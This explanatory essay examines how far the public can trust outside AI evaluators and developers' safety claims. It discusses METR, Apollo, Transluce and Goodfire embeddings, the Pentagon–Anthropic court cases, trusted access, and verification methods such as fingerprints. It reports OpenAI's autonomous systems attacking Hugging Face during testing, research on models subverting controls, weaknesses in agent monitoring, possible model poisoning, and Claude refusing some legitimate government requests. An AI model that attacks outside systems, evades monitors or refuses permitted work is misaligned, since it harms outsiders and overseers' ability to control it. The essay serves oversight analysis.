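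Even if an assumption of this kind is correct, it covers only the model's intent. A model that never works against its overseers can still miss the same mistakes as the model it checks. Gasser's term "benign" would describe such a model better, because it allows for accidents.

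## Outside evaluators as trusted parties

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can test what it does, but can't see how the developer trained it or what the model did inside the company before release. For that, the hospital has to rely on an outside evaluator, an organisation separate from the developer that tests models or inspects the developer's practices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes such evaluators as crucial to "trusted adoption" of advanced AI, where "trusted" means something like "confident". In the security sense, the evaluator itself becomes trusted once people act on its verdict and a wrong verdict could do harm.

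### When an evaluator is trusted

Suppose the policy is that no company releases a model that could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. If the law allows a release whenever a particular evaluator approves it, and nobody else checks, one mistaken approval can break the policy, so the evaluator is trusted for this policy. If the evaluator instead only publishes reports that no company, regulator or customer acts on, its mistakes can't affect what gets released, so it is not trusted for this policy, however good its work is.

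An evaluator with no power over releases can still be trusted for a different policy, such as that the public finds out when a developer's claims about risk are wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is in this position. In November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. Replying for the company on 4 December, White (2026) declined to supply the missing material, because it could help other developers move faster, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

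Anthropic can check METR's work and broadly agrees with the conclusions, but it has less reason to object to errors in its favor than to errors that make it look bad. Outsiders therefore depend most on METR itself to catch the errors that favor Anthropic.

### From the model to the verdict

An outside evaluator's verdict depends first on what the evaluator can access. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that independent auditors can usually reach a model only through its public interface, and rarely see its training data or code. If a company leaves out a record, by accident or on purpose, an evaluator can analyse everything else correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Talking to staff can reveal such gaps. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees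 "help you find your blind spots".

The evaluator also has to test the right version. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators may also have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, includes cases in which the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with two early versions of GPT-5.5 and the UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch. If the developer changes the model after the test, an accurate verdict may apply only to a version that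 no customer will use.

An evaluator also has to protect its own test questions, because a model can pass from memory if they leak into its training data. METR (2026), a security update, describes two near-misses. In March attackers stole a key to METR's account for running public models and used up a substantial amount of credit, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds the secrets of several competing developers is a trusted party for those secrets, however good its tests are. Adding evaluators can therefore increase the risk of a leak even if it makes the verdict more reliable.

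Even complete evidence needs interpreting. METR found that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible readings. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie outright. She adds that, as far as possible, outsiders should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions. If the evidence is public, they can form their own view and find out which evaluators are competent.

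Redaction takes away some of that protection, as a case described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement is consistent with that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers learned of the difference only because an outsider had seen both versions.

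METR also has the right to disclose that a company redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In a review of OpenAI's methods, METR (2025) disclosed even a minor redaction, noting that it had removed a comparison with an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request and that its conclusions had not changed. Readers of such a notice know that something is missing, but they still have to trust METR about how much it matters.

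Finally, the verdict has to reach somebody in time to be useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out in May but covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally up to 16 March. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn partway through. If the one with the most to hide had done so, readers might have known less about it than about the other three.

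### The arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work on this basis. Anthropic says it uses evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can look at the material and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

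EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes their access to internal tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it has no veto over what METR publishes.

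OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. The more detailed terms in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

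| Evaluator | Scope | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and from how it builds them | Six staff; redactions but no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
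| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Von Arx complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme,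 which OpenAI undertook voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of the September promise, and the published terms support him on both points.

Some of the terms also work as vetoes over particular evidence, which makes the lack of a general veto less important. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce's restriction is more serious, since some of the worst risks Apollo describes arise while a model is used only inside the company.

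Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, reports testimony that this committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, though it also questions the oversight's independence. An unpublished finding could therefore still stop a release, but outsiders would have to trust the committee to act on it.

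### The Evaluator Forum's five conditions

In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called on every leading AI company to meet at least five conditions for embedding outside evaluators.

1. Evaluators are independent. They keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
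2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Any redaction process has a time limit and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
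5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

The fifth condition protects the start of the process that leads from the model to the verdict, and the third protects the end. The first and fourth protect the analysis from pressure. The second is useful even when nobody is under pressure, because another evaluator may notice if an honest one misreads the evidence.

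The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's own standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, as an example of terms the industry could adopt and enforce. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, and will also report which access requests OpenAI refused. Readers of that report should be able to see where a mistake might have entered, even if Transluce could not have prevented it.

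Goodfire is the hardest of the four to judge against the first condition. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but customers have less reason to treat its results as an outside evaluation.

### The dispute over independence

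Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported for Axios the same day as the letter that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too closely tied to the leading companies. Critics had singled out people at METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, partly for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

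METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Others told Curi that AI research has always been a small community, and that people who have worked for the developers are well suited to evaluating their models.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

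METR's reply deals well with money and the timing of Christiano's appointment, but not with friendship or access. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could afford to pay for that use, but it couldn't buy a desk inside Anthropic if Anthropic withdrew the offer.

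METR's published findings are better evidence of how it behaves. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In October, METR reported that one of its employees, working with someone from Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

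An evaluator that existed to reassure the public would be unlikely to publish all this. But a company can accept findings like these without giving up a product, so they are weaker evidence of what METR would do if a finding might end its access, or if the decision to withhold a model worth billions depended on the judgement of evaluators with friends at the company. Keeping staff with close ties to the company out of the final judgement would help, and METR could still use their knowledge in the investigation.

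### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies are a well-known precedent for the fear that a gatekeeper will go easy on the company it inspects. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A triple-A rating meant that default was very unlikely. Many investors had no practical way to examine the mortgages themselves, and financial regulations treated highly rated securities as safer. Much of the financial system trusted the agencies in the engineer's sense.

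The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The banks chose which agencies to hire and could take their business elsewhere, much like the vendors who shopped for a lenient laboratory to certify their chips. Moody's had also given too little weight to the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices, which could make thousands of apparently separate mortgages fail together.

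METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they assess, so the comparison with credit rating agencies is inexact. But access can create some of the same pressure as a fee, because a company can choose a friendlier evaluator next time. The law also relied on ratings, so a pension fund could cite a rule to justify buying a triple-A bond. No rule yet entitles Anthropic to release a model because METR is satisfied.

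AI evaluators' verdicts are also harder to check than those of the credit rating agencies. Anyone can compare thousands of old ratings with the defaults that followed, which is how the inquiry could quantify Moody's failure. There have not been thousands of AI catastrophes to compare with earlier verdicts, and a model wrongly called safe may happen not to cause one. Readers therefore have to judge an evaluator mainly by its methods and evidence, which companies redact.

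Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, beginning with money from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then not depend on the one company it was examining, but all evaluators paid from the fund would share the same source of money. If the companies also controlled the fund, they could pressure all of its evaluators at once.

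### How far an audit rests on the company's word

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues that proposes ranking audits of AI developers on four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lowest level, the auditor examines a system for a limited time and has to accept much of what the company says. At the highest, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. At the levels in between, the auditor relies progressively less on the company's word.

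Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An auditor could read the developer's list of uses and test the monitoring on a sample of them. That would reveal monitoring that doesn't work, but not a use missing from the list. To find a missing use, the auditor would need evidence from another source, perhaps records of which chips were running and when. An audit that used such evidence would deserve a higher level because it could succeed even if the list were incomplete.

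As with the Common Criteria, a company could earn a high level for a claim that hardly matters. But a buyer can at least learn from the level how much honesty the audit assumed, which they can't learn from the phrase "independently audited".

Technology can also reduce what each side has to assume about the other. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs. AVERI did not want Google to see its test questions, and Google did not want AVERI to have the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Both were encrypted and placed in a protected environment on Google's hardware, after each side had approved the code that would run there. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, so the pilot helped the two parties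 more than the public.

The method relies on attestation. TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a machine could forge an attestation, and Google owned the machine used here. If its chips have a similar weakness, AVERI still had to trust Google not to open the server. But Google would have had to mount a deliberate and risky attack to see the questions, whereas in an ordinary test AVERI would simply have sent them to Google's computers.

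### Whether several evaluators are independent

Using four evaluators instead of one may add less safety than it seems to, because they may share causes of error, like the factory inspectors. If each has a 20% chance of missing a certain danger, and 30% of those misses come from a shared cause, the common-cause formula gives about a 6% chance that all four miss it. If their errors were independent, the chance would be only 0.16%. Nobody has measured the shared fraction for AI evaluators, so 30% is only an illustration.

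The most serious shared cause is probably the evidence. OpenAI's assessors may have different employers and theories, but they all read records that OpenAI supplies. If OpenAI's monitoring never recorded one use of a model, four assessors could read the log carefully and all of them would miss it. Evaluators can also share methods. If two of them use the same AI model to search millions of lines of transcripts, they will tend to overlook the same things, as AI judges do. Common funders and friends can make several evaluators reluctant to say the same thing, so they matter more for findings that could hurt an evaluator who published them than for technical mistakes.

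The four assessors at OpenAI also do largely different jobs. Apollo and METR both examine misbehaviour during training, so one might catch the other's mistake, but Goodfire is less likely to notice an error in Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests. Having four evaluators is useful because they can examine more than one could, but many questions still have only one outside evaluator.

A second opinion is worth more when it draws on evidence the company did not supply. In the Hugging Face incident, a victim outside OpenAI presumably kept its own records. When a failure stays inside the developer, there may be no outside records.

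### Whether an imperfect evaluator is better than none

Defenders of these programmes can fairly say that critics are comparing them with an ideal. Review by six METR employees, even with some redactions, is better than no outside review, and the weaknesses they have found support this. But whether the public is safer also depends on what everyone else does once an evaluator is there.

Suppose a developer's own tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an outside evaluator's tests independently miss 20%. Together they miss 2%, so even a mediocre evaluator cuts the risk of missing a dangerous model to a fifth. But suppose the developer relaxes because somebody else is checking, and its own tests come to miss half of the dangerous models. Together they then miss 10%, the same as the developer originally missed alone. If the developer stops testing, they miss 20%, twice as many as with no evaluator.

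A regulator who drops an inspection because METR has already looked, or a hospital that skips its own trial, can have the same effect. The Evaluator Forum's letter and Transluce both say that embedded evaluation should add to other oversight, not replace it. A developer that announces a new outside evaluator could make this easier to check by publishing how much testing it still does itself.

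## AI developers as trusted parties

Like outside evaluators, users and governments depend on what a developer tells them, because it is often the only party that knows the facts.

| What the developer tells others | Who relies on it | What an outsider can check without help |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answers a request | Users | Whether the answers resemble those of the named model |
| How it trained the model | Buyers and regulators | Very little |
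| Whether the model changed after testing | Evaluators and their readers | Whether its answers have shifted noticeably |
| Who can alter the model | Governments and large customers | Very little, unless the customer controls the machines it runs on |
| What incidents have happened | Regulators and the public | Incidents that harmed somebody outside the company |
| Whether a promised pause took place | Rival developers, governments and the public | Almost nothing |

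Suppose a developer secretly sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model. If a user could always recognise the cheaper model's answers, about 300 requests would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. But two models often give similar answers, and a developer that knew who was testing could always send the testers' requests to the promised model.

Taking a developer's word also assumes that the developer knows the truth. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, writes that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI could have given an honest but wrong answer if a regulator had asked during those five days whether its models had attacked anyone.

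A promised pause is the hardest item in the table to check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that, after the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. During the two-week pause, the company made its research environments more secure. The five-part statement of trust for that pause might look like this.

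| Part | The two-week pause |
|---|---|
| Who relies on whom | Governments, rival developers and the public rely on OpenAI |
| For what | To stop the training it said it had stopped |
| What breaks | Models keep getting more capable in environments that OpenAI has not finished securing |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own announcement |
| Fallback | None, unless an employee speaks up |

Better evidence would be hard to get from outside because the pause was partial. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Someone monitoring a data centre's electricity use could not tell whether the chips were doing permitted or forbidden work.

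### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts considered what a vendor's power over its model means for a customer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

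In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use a law that would treat it as essential to national security and compel it to comply. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
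|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on national security systems | Section 4713, on federal purchases of information technology |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

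The government first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could do neither. It told the D.C. Circuit that it loses all access once the department deploys the model, as Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can only offer a newly trained model to replace it. The department and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

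Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found no articulable reason to expect covert sabotage. She noted that the day after the department finalised the designation, the official who wrote its risk assessment told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, though her ruling left the department free to buy AI from another company.

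The appeals court gave more weight to what Anthropic builds into Claude. According to the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), restrictions Anthropic had trained into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure the model would work as needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over the model was a security risk. It rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the department was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to the company's opinions about regulation.

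Anthropic's victory in California did not undo the other designation. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports the government's argument that the two designations were separate actions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published that day, predicted that it would probably agree.

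### Any vendor, or this one

The government's best argument is that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to its use, can create an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises this argument from a brief the institute filed on the government's side. An engineer would call such a vendor trusted. The argument is correct, does not depend on anything Anthropic did, and applies to every company that supplies a model to the military. Lin made a similar observation in Anthropic's favour, that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection.

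Replacing Anthropic with another company leaves that risk in place, because the department then depends on the new company's updates. The department already tests every new version, and it could reduce the dependence further by keeping the old version until the new one passes and having a second company's model ready. But testing can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor, so some risk remains with any vendor.

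Whether Anthropic is trustworthy is a separate question that depends on the security policy. If the policy requires the model to carry out every lawful order, Anthropic had said openly that it would not agree to this, and the department could reasonably have chosen another supplier for that reason alone. If the policy forbids the supplier from secretly tampering with the model, an open refusal is poor evidence of a breach, because a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and say nothing. MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026) reports that Anthropic pointed out in its brief that Hegseth had found no malicious code or hidden access.

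The facts in the majority's summary mostly concern the first policy. Refusals and contract disputes show that Claude might not do a job, which is a real problem for an army, but a customer can discover most refusals by testing the model before relying on it. The two disputed restrictions were also purely contractual, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Section 4713 is worded broadly enough that the majority could treat an unreliable supplier much like a hostile one. CCIA, an industry group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this creates uncertainty for contractors generally.

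### "Trusted access"

In "trusted access" schemes, the developer vets users and gives those it trusts a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. OpenAI calls its scheme for security work Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and also gave government partners access. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos only weeks after the Pentagon had called Anthropic a security risk.

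These schemes exist because honest and dishonest users often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that AI can help defenders find weaknesses in software and attackers exploit them. A safeguard that blocks every such request also stops the defenders. Similarly, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then arranged suitable access.

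Vetting can establish who an applicant is, where they work and what they say they will do with the model. It is weaker evidence of what they intend, and it can't show what they will do next year. John Walker passed the Navy's checks years before he began to spy. A user who receives the stronger model becomes a trusted party, because they can now break the policy against using it for attacks. The name "trusted access" covers both the user's permission to use the model and the evidence from vetting that they are trustworthy.

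Vetting also does little about stolen accounts. Suppose 500 honest organisations each give 200 employees access, making 100,000 accounts. If thieves take over one account in 10,000 each year, they get ten, even though the developer judged every applicant correctly. The developer could reduce the damage by monitoring vetted users, limiting each account and withdrawing access quickly. It would then depend less on having judged people well, but customers would have to let it see more of their work.

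### OpenAI's account of its own safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards at the research, internal use and release stages. Outsiders can check very few of its main claims. The details about internet access and halting also appear in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| OpenAI's claim | What an outsider can check |
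|---|---|
| Frontier training has no live internet access | Nothing directly, though a victim's records could disprove it |
| A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet | Nothing |
| A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order | Nothing from outside, but OpenAI could demonstrate it to a witness |
| Its strongest models continually test the containment | Nothing |
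| It reviews a model before staff use it and again before release | What it publishes about the review |
| It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | Nothing |
| Released models have safeguards against misuse | A good deal, because users can try to get round them |

The claim about halting would be the easiest to prove to an invited assessor, who could give the order and time the result. But the test would cover only jobs that the central system knows about. Stopping quickly also helps only after a person or monitor has noticed a problem.

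If a job runs 1,000 agents, each taking one action every five seconds, they would take 7,000 more actions in the 35 seconds after a halt order. OpenAI staff also halt a process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The same agents could take 360,000 actions in that time. Both figures are small compared with what the agents could do in five days, the head start that Hugging Face had on OpenAI in the summer. An assessor would therefore learn more from planting a harmless escape attempt and timing how long OpenAI took to notice it.

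OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Some current runs may therefore lack a finished safety case. Outsiders could check a finished one for missing steps only if OpenAI showed it to them.

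### Claims that others can check

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that statements of principle were not enough to earn trust, and that developers should make verifiable claims, which are specific enough for others to find evidence for or against them. For example, someone with access to the records could verify "No training job had internet access in October", but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to verify.

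Brundage and his colleagues grouped their proposals into institutions, software and hardware. The institutional proposals included outside audits and shared records of AI incidents. The software proposals included audit trails, which log what a developer did so that others can reconstruct it later. The hardware proposals included secure chips and precise measurement of computing use. Such measurement could help verify a promised pause if it showed which job each chip was running, not just that it was busy.

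California has since made some disclosures mandatory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

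SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI had knowingly misdescribed its containment in November, it might have broken this rule. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers, who would probably worry more about public exposure.

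California's SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed. That report found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development, as Swift (2025) noted in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that, under SB 53, companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify what the companies say.

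So far California has made more progress on trusting AI developers than on checking them. Singer and colleagues think the state still needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Since finishing work on their assessment, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives incident reports. The assessment discloses these moves, so readers can allow for them. On 18 November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

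A company also has some control over what its framework covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet SB 53, applies to models the company has released. It applies to models used only inside the company "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. The attack on Hugging Face came from internal tests, and whether the framework covers such tests depends largely on how OpenAI interprets those cases. When it published the framework, OpenAI (2026) said its practices beyond current legal requirements remained in a separate document.

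### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what a company has left out of its records, such as the fact that a pause never happened. SB 53 protects employees who report certain serious dangers or violations of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. The protection covers employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another department or a contractor may not qualify.

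How much this helps depends on how many people know the truth. If 50 employees know that a pause is false, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

If only five know, the chance falls to about 23%. Even the higher figure is optimistic, because colleagues often have the same reasons to keep quiet, such as loyalty, fear of losing their jobs, and company stock. A company's silence about problems is therefore better evidence that there are none when many people would have to keep the secret and the law protects all of them if they speak up.

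### Proof of which model runs

Some claims can be checked by machines instead of people. For example, one method could show that customers are getting the same model that an evaluator tested.

1. The evaluator computes a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short number that in practice changes if anybody alters a single weight.
2. The evaluator publishes the fingerprint with the test results.
3. The developer's server uses attestation to report the fingerprint of the model it loads.
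4. The customer's software checks the report and compares the two fingerprints.

A matching fingerprint shows that the weights are the same if the hardware is sound, but the forged attestation reports of 2025 showed that this is not guaranteed. The fingerprint does not show how the developer trained the model. It also does not reveal changes to the standing instructions and filters around the model unless the evaluator includes them in the fingerprint. Cryptographers can prove, without relying on protected hardware, that a particular model produced an answer, but making such a proof takes far more computing than running the model.

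The method would address only part of the Pentagon's concern. The department could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had swapped the model it approved, but not to tell whether that model was already poisoned when it was approved.

### What checking costs

The usual objection to publishing tests is that doing so shows an adversary what to evade. Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort and now runs an AI company, replies that cryptographers faced the same objection decades ago and chose to publish their algorithms. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, since a model can memorise a published test, while a published cipher stays secure because its users keep their keys secret. Evaluators could publish their methods and some sample questions, but readers would then have to trust them about the questions they kept private.

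Similarly, if a government checks AI models in secret, people who rely on its verdicts are trusting the government as well as the developer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, by the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen, describes a voluntary White House process for assessing the cyber risks of advanced models. The White House has disclosed so little about the process that developers, Congress and the public struggle to judge how rigorous it is.

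Checking also creates security risks. Thieves might steal the secrets that assessors hold. A detailed public description of a developer's containment could also help attackers, and if it ended up in a later model's training data, that model might learn how its developer watches for misbehaviour.

Safeguards take computing power and time too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, so work that used to take ten days would take about twelve on the same chips. A developer that adds the monitoring falls behind rivals that skip it, which is one reason to prefer rules that apply to everyone.

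Fingerprints can also delay repairs, because even a harmless repair changes the model's fingerprint. If a developer had to wait for evaluators to retest every version, customers would keep using a model with a known flaw in the meantime. The developer could instead release the repair at once and publish the new fingerprint marked as untested. A hospital, for example, could then switch immediately or keep the tested version until the evaluators finished.
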